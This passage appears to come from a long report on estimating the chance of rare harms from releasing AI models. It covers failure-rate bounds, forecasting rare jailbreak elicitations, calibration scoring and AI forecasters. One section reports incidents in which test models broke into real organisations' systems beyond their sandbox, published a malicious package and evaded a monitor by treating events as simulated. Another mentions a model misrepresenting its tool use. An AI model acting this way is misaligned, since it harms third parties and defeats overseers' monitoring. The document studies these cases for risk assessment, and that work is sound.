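For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, a rate that would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

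| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests are all clean | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 |

The last three rows look nearly the same in testing but differ a hundredfold in use. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million runs without a failure. That is possible for tasks that take little compute, but far harder for a hacking test that takes a model ten hours. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million runs per test on school mathematics problems, and where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound was still 5.3 per million. The rule of three would give 3 per million; the higher figure matches a 99% interval.

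To get a best estimate rather than a bound, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to the count and one run to the total, so no failures in 1,000 runs gives an estimate of 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05%. With so little data, though, the estimate depends mostly on what one believed beforehand.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Ten prompts run a hundred times each are much weaker evidence than a thousand different prompts run once each. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

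### Extrapolating from rare failures

When a model passes a test, the developer can learn more by measuring how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with elicitation probabilities, which are the chances that the model gives a harmful answer to each prompt. A model might refuse a prompt on the first try but give dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries. The highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts can be used to predict the highest in a much larger set.

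The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor, which is 2/3 in this invented example.

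| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Running the first 1,000 prompts once each would probably not reveal this failure, but an attacker using the worst of a million prompts would need about 15 tries on average to trigger it.

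The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Most of these errors were about tiny probabilities, but the method is meant to estimate those. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

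The "deployment" in these experiments was a larger batch of prompts from the same generator. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and users find new purposes for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues didn't test either kind of change. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small beta test, which helps with ordinary users more than with attackers.

To forecast how often a new model will misbehave, Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and let the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access can test the forecast.

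Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, and think they can fix many of them.

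Overall, the simulation worked about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. But the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by at least half, and a developer would most want to know about those changes before a release.

For the example event, the method has two gaps. The study left out traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and from outside developers' software, where a serious attacker would probably work. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

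Importance sampling is one way to reach such failures. The developer samples from an altered model that fails often, and weights each failure by how much less likely the real model is to produce it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the real model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate for the real model is 0.002%. However, the altered model may fail in different ways from the real one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that when the sample from its altered model missed many of the real model's failures, estimates of this kind were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure turned up. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the real model and devote more of the budget to half-finished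 answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

All these methods estimate how often a model misbehaves. In the chain for the example event, they could improve the 0.3 estimate for the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, but not the estimates of how many attackers there are or what an attack costs.

### The 2026 break-ins as frequency data

Incidents are the closest thing to outcome data, and one set published in 2026 included the number of test runs reviewed. In July, Anthropic searched old cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, in which models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet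 access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

The rate is 3/141,006, or about 2 in 100,000. If the events are rare and independent, a count of three gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the expected number, or a rate between 0.4 and 6 in 100,000. The interval spans a factor of fourteen because it is based on only three events.

The numerator and denominator are both questionable. Four runs attacked the same company, so the three incidents involved six runs, and counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate. The denominator, 141,006, is the number of runs in which Claude "could have obtained" internet access. thezvi describes all of them as having had access, which goes further than Anthropic does. If, for example, only 1,000 of them had a working connection, the rate of incidents among those would be 0.3%.

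Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It can't simply be added to the other three because it lies outside the 141,006 runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The count also excludes a separate incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

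| Set of cases | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 141,006 test runs | 3 incidents | 2 in 100,000 |
| Wider scan, 481 million transcripts | 4 incidents | 0.8 in 100 million |
| Simulated re-creation with Mythos 5, 150 runs | Severely harmful act in 82% of runs | 82,000 in 100,000 |

This is a real example of the reference class problem. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, whereas the re-creation gave it a task it could solve only by going out of bounds and used an automated tester to try to provoke it. In the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

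None of these rates applies directly to customers, because the models in the incidents had been told to attack something, ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. Few customers' sessions are like that. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its tests suggest that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But customers run far more sessions than testers do, and some of them try to get around the filters.

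The incidents were also not independent, because all four came from tests that the same partner built with the same kind of configuration error. The interval of 0.4 to 6 is therefore too narrow, and the rate partly measures how often people misconfigure tests. A developer estimating its own risk would learn more from the individual cases than from the rate. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so passing such checks was weaker evidence than it had seemed, for Mythos 5 and probably for similar models.

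### Near misses and missing reports

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data, if someone can work out how much of the good outcome was luck. One of the models in the incidents broke into a company's systems, realised that they were real, and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign. Later, Anthropic reran the model many times from the point where it had stopped. The model backed off in only about 5% of the reruns, which gives a rough estimate of how likely it was to stop.

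Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 outside systems before the repository removed it, about an hour after publication. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. With a more popular package name, the victims might have been ordinary businesses.

Incident counts also leave out incidents that nobody notices. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins, so a public database that relied on victims' reports would have recorded none. A developer's own monitoring may miss incidents too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the transcript afterwards, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A developer that thinks it detects a quarter of incidents should multiply its count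 by four, but it usually has to guess its detection rate.

A staged release can supply better data, because the developer can watch a small group of users closely. For the example event, three months without a billion-dollar attack would change almost nothing, since nearly everyone expected that anyway. Smaller events are more useful. In the earlier simulation, an expert's view of the share of attempts that get past the safeguards was a Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 7, and a mean of 30%. Updating it only takes addition:

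new α = 3 + attempts that got past

new β = 7 + attempts that the safeguards stopped

Suppose the developer sees 20 serious attempts in the first stage, of which 2 get past the safeguards. The new mean is 5/30, or 17%, and with the other inputs unchanged, the chance of the example event falls from 0.6% to about 0.3%. If another 4 attempts got past the safeguards without anyone noticing, the right mean is 9/34, or 26%, and the event's probability is about 0.5%. Counting those 4 attempts removes most of the apparent improvement. Developers are most likely to miss successful attempts like these, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards has often got past the monitoring as well.

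Early users may also differ from later ones. If the developer vets the first group, it mostly learns how honest organisations use the model, while attackers wait for general release. The developer can partly make up for this by paying testers to attack the safeguards during the first stage and by continuing to update its estimate each time it widens access. Whether the information justifies the delay depends on what the developer would do differently with it.

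## Checking calibration when the events are rare

Tests and incidents can move an estimate, but they don't show whether the people behind it habitually guess too high or too low. To find that out, someone has to compare their past probabilities with what happened. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a grade, and two rules are in common use:

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

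Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The grader averages each score over many forecasts, and lower is better for both scores. A 70% forecast of rain gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Its logarithmic scores in the same two cases are 0.36 and 1.20.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the chance is p but says q, their expected Brier score is

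p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second is zero only if q equals p. Without the squaring, the rule wouldn't be proper. Someone graded on the plain distance between forecast and outcome would get the best expected score by saying 0% for any event they think is less likely than not, whether they believe its probability is 1% or 40%.

### Splitting the Brier score

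In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. The grader first groups the forecasts by the probability stated:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = average of (stated probability − frequency in the group)²

resolution = average of (frequency in the group − overall frequency)²

uncertainty = overall frequency × (1 − overall frequency)

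The averages are over all forecasts, so larger groups count for more. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination, and uncertainty depends only on the events. These are the scores for the three weather forecasters from the hypothetical town where it rains on 30 days in 100.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
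|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (always 30%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Ben (60% or 10%) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Cora (95% or 50%) | 0.145 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.295 | 0.91 |

Cora comes last on both scores, and the split shows that miscalibration accounts for the whole gap between her and Ben.

A calibration table shows where such errors lie. Suppose a release committee has made 140 now-resolved forecasts about tests, jailbreaks and attacks.

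| Probability given | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 19 |

This committee's estimates seem too low. If they were calibrated and the events were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance that 21 or more of the 30 events in the 50% row would happen. The top row, the one nearest to a release decision, provides very little information. The chance that none of its events happen is 61% if their true rate is 1%, and still 22% if it is 3%.

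### Why rare events defeat the scores

Suppose the true probability of the example event is 1%. Each penalty below is how much an answer worsens the expected score compared with saying 1%.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

When the true risk is 1%, understating it tenfold worsens the expected Brier score by 0.000081, less than 1% of the 0.0099 that a perfect forecaster expects. Overstating it tenfold worsens the score by a hundred times as much. A forecast of "impossible" also gets a better expected score than a forecast of 3%, which is a terrible incentive for a release committee to create.

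*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, while the logarithmic score depends on relative ones. It compares the two scores for events with a true probability of 0.001 and suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that meteorologists should stop using it because, in simple cases, it favors the forecast that seems intuitively worse. The logarithmic score is the better choice for release risks. Its infinite penalty when an event forecast at 0% happens is awkward in practice, but a committee can ban forecasts of 0%.

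Neither rule can make up for a lack of events, though. If 100 independent releases each have a 1% risk, there is a 37% chance that no event occurs. In that case, under both rules, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time scores better than one who correctly said 1%, and a forecaster who said 0% every time scores better than either.

The number of quiet releases needed to reject a 1% risk at the 95% level comes from the same sum as the rule of three:

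0.99^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 300

At ten comparable releases a year, that would take 30 years, and rejecting a risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 releases. An estimate that is too low can be shown wrong much sooner. If every release carried a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one event in twenty releases would be only 2%. But a committee would learn that its estimate was too low in this way only after a billion-dollar attack.

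Looking for whoever saw a disaster coming is a bad way to grade forecasters. Suppose an event follows 10 of 1,000 releases. On those ten, someone who always said 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and someone who always said 1% gets 0.98, where lower is better. Over all 1,000 releases, the scores are 0.25 and 0.0099. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that a proper score stops being proper when the grader selects cases by their outcome, but stays proper when the grader selects them by the forecast. A committee can therefore grade forecasters on every release that someone gave more than a 5% chance of the event, but not on only the releases that went wrong. For forecasts of amounts, such as the cost of an attack, *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers scores that put more weight on the extreme end of the range without rewarding people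 for always predicting disaster.

### Questions with quicker answers

The example event is too rare to give forecasters a track record, so the committee has to test them on other questions. Seed questions from the same field, which Cooke's method uses to weight experts, can reveal an expert whose ranges are too narrow. But they test the 5th and 95th percentiles, so they show how well someone estimates a 1 in 20 chance rather than a 1 in 1,000 chance.

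The committee could check calibration at lower probabilities by collecting many unrelated, unlikely events that resolve within weeks, such as a named criminal group attacking a hospital or a particular software flaw appearing in a government warning. Out of 300 independent events that a forecaster rates at 1%, about three should happen. If nine or more do, the estimates are probably too low, since a calibrated forecaster would see that many only about 0.4% of the time. This tests whether a forecaster's 1% estimates are accurate for familiar kinds of events, but not whether the forecaster understands an attack of a kind that has never occurred.

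Near-term indicators are more closely related to the decision. The committee forecasts steps towards a billion-dollar attack, such as a public jailbreak within 90 days or the number of serious attempts in the first six months, so it can check its forecasts without waiting for such an attack. Good forecasts of these steps would support the estimates of the first two inputs in the chain for the example event. They would provide little evidence about the last input, the share of successful attacks that cost more than $1 billion.

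An indicator also has to remain in use until its resolution date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a survey of 421 people, mostly early-career AI professionals who expected fast progress. One set of questions was about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities during 2025.

| Rating | Median probability of a rise | Result |
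|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Rose |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | No result, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge any forecaster. The fourth forecast shows the problem with using indicators that the developer can redefine or abolish.

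Forecasting test results before the tests run gives the fastest feedback. A developer that runs 40 tests on each new model can collect 40 outcomes in a week, though they will be closely related. These forecasts show whether the committee understands what the model can do, but not whether it knows how many criminals want to use the model. In the same survey, the median forecast for the end-of-2025 score on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles used in SaferAI's risk models, was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%.

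### Grading people on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasts without needing an outcome. Forecasters join one of two separate groups, and each is scored on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the other group's members are capable and trying hard, a forecaster's best guess at that median should be their own best guess at the truth.

The method gives no one a reason to do any research if everyone in both groups expects everyone else to say 0%, because saying 0% then wins the prize. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a simple model this problem does not arise if everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard and that anyone who works hard will reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI risk, where people have worked hard for months and still disagreed by a factor of a hundred.

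They also tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Prizes depended on the Brier score in one group and on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters in another. A third group knew that its prizes would be drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error in standardised units.

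| Group | Error of the best estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Graded on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Graded on the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not graded | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as scoring against real outcomes for best estimates, and slightly worse for whole ranges. But the superforecasters on the panel were more accurate than any of the three groups on best estimates, so people who tried to predict the panel's answers were trying to predict something close to the truth. Nobody knows whether any panel is that accurate about AI catastrophes. If both groups share a blind spot, reciprocal scoring rewards people whose answers reflect it.

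This scoring method can also penalise inside knowledge, because a forecaster who has seen something the other group hasn't does best by ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to use large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. That doesn't help with an unreleased model, because outsiders can't find a worrying test result that the developer shows only to its own staff, so both groups need the same documents. Two friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organiser should keep the group membership secret.

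For the example event, reciprocal scoring is useful mainly because it gives people a reason to work on a question that may never produce an informative outcome. A good reciprocal score shows that someone can predict what careful people will say. This is some evidence that they thought carefully, but it isn't direct evidence about how likely the rare event is.

### Calibration training

Practice with feedback improves calibration. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published an experiment in which people gave 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and got feedback on their calibration after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. During the Good Judgment Project, a long forecasting experiment on world politics, a training module that took less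 than an hour improved Brier scores by about 6% to 11%.

Training takes only an hour, so a release panel should have it, but the feedback concerns ordinary probabilities. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko recalls worrying as a beginner about whether something was 30% or 40% likely. After about sixty resolved forecasts, a forecaster can begin to tell which is right. No training course can offer the same feedback on whether a release risk is 0.1% or 1%, and a trainee who learns to avoid extreme answers might even start rounding 0.1% up to 5%.

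### Track records, from world politics to AI

The Good Judgment Project is the main reason anyone trusts superforecasters. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in tournaments funded by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, on questions about elections, conflicts and economies. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell apart events that would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This was a real achievement in discrimination. It concerned questions that mostly resolved within a year, often about events far more common than a catastrophe. (Language models have since caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running set of such questions.)

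AI has been much harder to forecast. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute looked up the probabilities participants had assigned to the results AI achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
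| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. If the four outcomes were independent, the full set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same general improvement in language models drove all four, so they weren't independent, and the experts' actual lead is much smaller.

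Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Their errors didn't always run in one direction, because both expected green hydrogen to be cheaper and carbon capture to be far greater by 2024 than they were. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is the same scoring problem as before, since an algorithm that always predicts no change scores well until a change occurs.

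Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion about AI by comparing 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. As a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, Todd had forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

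The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

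The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. In November, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as noting that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

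No single miss proves that anyone was miscalibrated. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts regard the run of misses as one large correlated failure. If ten events each have a 5% chance and all depend entirely on the same cause, all ten have a 5% chance of happening together. Others suspect the forecasting method, because starting from past rates and adjusting slightly may work badly in a field that is speeding up. The second explanation now seems more likely, because the misses have continued through several rounds of forecasts, each made with knowledge of earlier misses.

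A release committee should probably raise its forecasts of AI test scores, just as one could lower Cora's forecasts, but the record on harm is too mixed to justify the same correction. In the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters expected far more people to succeed with AI's help than actually did, and Epoch AI's respondents overestimated how worried the American public would become about technology. Raising every forecast would correct the capability forecasts but might well make the others less accurate.

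### Do short questions predict the long ones?

There are some reasons to think that forecasting skill carries over from short-range to long-range questions. The habits behind good short-term forecasts, such as looking for base rates and giving consistent answers, should help with any question. People who predict other forecasters' answers well also tend to do better on short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten calls one study of forecasts over 25 years the lone bright spot in research on long-range accuracy. In that study, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

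The most direct test is still the persuasion tournament, which found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. It may have missed one because 38 questions were too few, or because the groups were too similar in accuracy to tell apart. More questions resolve in 2030.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI-caused extinction has no reference class from which to take a rate and no tested theory from which to derive one, whereas physics helps estimate the risk of an asteroid strike. On this view, a good record of forecasting elections can't validate a probability of extinction, because the two forecasts come from different kinds of reasoning. The essay supports quantitative forecasting in general and objects specifically to using AI extinction probabilities in public policy.

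That objection applies much less to the example event. Billion-dollar cyberattacks have happened, criminals' motives are familiar, and the window is 12 months. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. But they argue that better forecasts would be worth having even if the gains reached only one to five years ahead, a range that includes the example event. The difficulty with the example event is that it is rare, which a short window doesn't change.

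A bad record on short questions is therefore a good reason to distrust someone's 1% estimate, but a good record is a much weaker reason to trust it. If an expert has repeatedly underestimated models' test scores, the committee should check whether the expert's low estimate for the example event assumes the model is weaker than it is.

### A forecast log

A committee can only learn from forecasts it wrote down. These invented log entries are for the example model, which the developer releases to everyone on June 1, 2027.

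| Entered | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2027 | Will outside testers get around the safeguards within two weeks? | 25% | No | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| May 3, 2027 | Will the model solve at least 80% of a new hacking test? | 35% | Yes | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| May 28, 2027 | Will anyone publish a working jailbreak within 90 days of release? | 6% | No | 0.004 | 0.06 |
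| May 28, 2027 | Will the developer detect ten or more serious attempts by December 1? | 45% | Yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| May 28, 2027 | Will the example event happen after general release? | 0.9% | Open until December 2029 | | |
| May 28, 2027 | Will the equivalent event happen after release to vetted users only? | 0.3% | Void, because the developer chose general release | | |

The first forecast uses the earlier assumptions that the testers get around the safeguards of 60% of models that later suffer a public jailbreak and 10% of the others. With a 30% chance of a public jailbreak, the forecast is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. The 0.9% in the fifth row is the estimate after the testers failed.

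The four resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.20, but four are too few to show whether the committee is well calibrated. After a hundred entries, the committee could draw up a calibration table and check, for instance, whether it keeps underestimating test scores. The entry for the example event stays open for two and a half years, and by then the developer will probably have released several more models.

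Each entry should also record every member's own forecast, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the evidence people had seen, and who will decide the outcome. If someone changes the question, the old entry should stay in the log with the reason for the change. Otherwise the committee could quietly drop its embarrassing forecasts.

Even a perfect log contains no outcomes for withheld models, so the estimates for those models can't be graded. Grading the estimates for released models is still fair as long as the estimates alone decide which models are released. If the board also withholds models because of worries that never reached the committee, the released models will have a better safety record than the committee's methods alone would have produced.

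## Language models as forecasters and simulated experts

A committee that wants hundreds of forecasts will soon run out of people to make them. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of their research in half an hour. SaferAI's cyber risk models needed thousands of estimates, so simulated experts supplied most of them.

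Language models also let analysts repeat a forecast. A human expert remembers an earlier answer, but an analyst can give a fresh copy of a model the same question with one piece of evidence removed and see how much the answer changes. Hindustan Times describes startups that show their AI only the information available before some past event. The startups can then test changes to their method on questions whose answers they already know.

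### Accuracy on questions that resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have memorised the answers. Software generates the benchmark's "dataset" questions from public data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are often about one-off events. Entrants can search the web, combine several models or train a model for the task.

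*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. For each system, it gives a p-value, roughly the chance that superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin if they and the system were equally accurate.

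| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these p-values is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the institute can't rule out that the systems are as good as the superforecasters. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because a test with too few questions could fail to detect that a system is slightly worse. The institute adds that the 95% intervals overlap a lot and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

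Lightning Rod, which sells a forecasting model, quotes overall leaderboard scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own entry in fourth place. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Earlier in 2026, the closest AI had scored 75.8 to the superforecasters' 80.3, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

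Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in whether AI systems match them. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute accounts for the time difference with a statistical extrapolation, which it concedes grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place against people forecasting at the same time. The parity claim looks right to within a few points.

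A different weakness bears more directly on release decisions. Dominus (2026) points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question, so a system can do well on these questions by staying close to a number that other people worked out. By August 11, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than that price, and none had demonstrably beaten it. No market offers a price for the example event.

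Models are also less well tested on conditional questions. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its staff expected gradual improvement but thought models still trailed the best superforecasters. The added risk of a release is the difference between two conditional forecasts, so a developer who used models to estimate it would be relying on them for a type of forecast at which they are less proven.

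### Forecasts of quantities that grow fast

A yes-or-no score can hide very poor forecasts of quantities. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast five percentiles for quantities that grow at an accelerating rate but may suddenly reverse, such as cases in an epidemic. In 50 simulated epidemics, more capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear before the same kind of crash, the correlation was +0.61. More capable models also did worse on real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation.

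The stronger models noticed the growth and extended it too far, mainly in their 90th percentiles. For that percentile, the penalty is

0.1 × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

0.9 × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher

Suppose two models forecast the number of serious attempts in the example event. Both give a 95% chance of more than 10, but one puts the 90th percentile at 60 and the other at 6,000. If there are 25 attempts, their penalties are 3.5 and 597.5, but they get the same Brier score on whether there would be more than 10.

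Knowing the subject didn't reliably improve the models' forecasts. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, then gave a median about seven million times too high. Within the study, greater capability made the problem worse, though today's models are stronger than those tested and may have overcome it. Cyberattacks could easily follow a similar pattern, growing rapidly until defenders catch up, so a developer that uses models to forecast attempted attacks should score the full range of each forecast.

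### AIRO

AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, puts questions about catastrophes to language models directly. The institute launched it in September 2026. According to its launch post and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the procedure runs weekly:

1. The institute picks the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and allows only one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.
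2. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources.
3. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their unweighted median.
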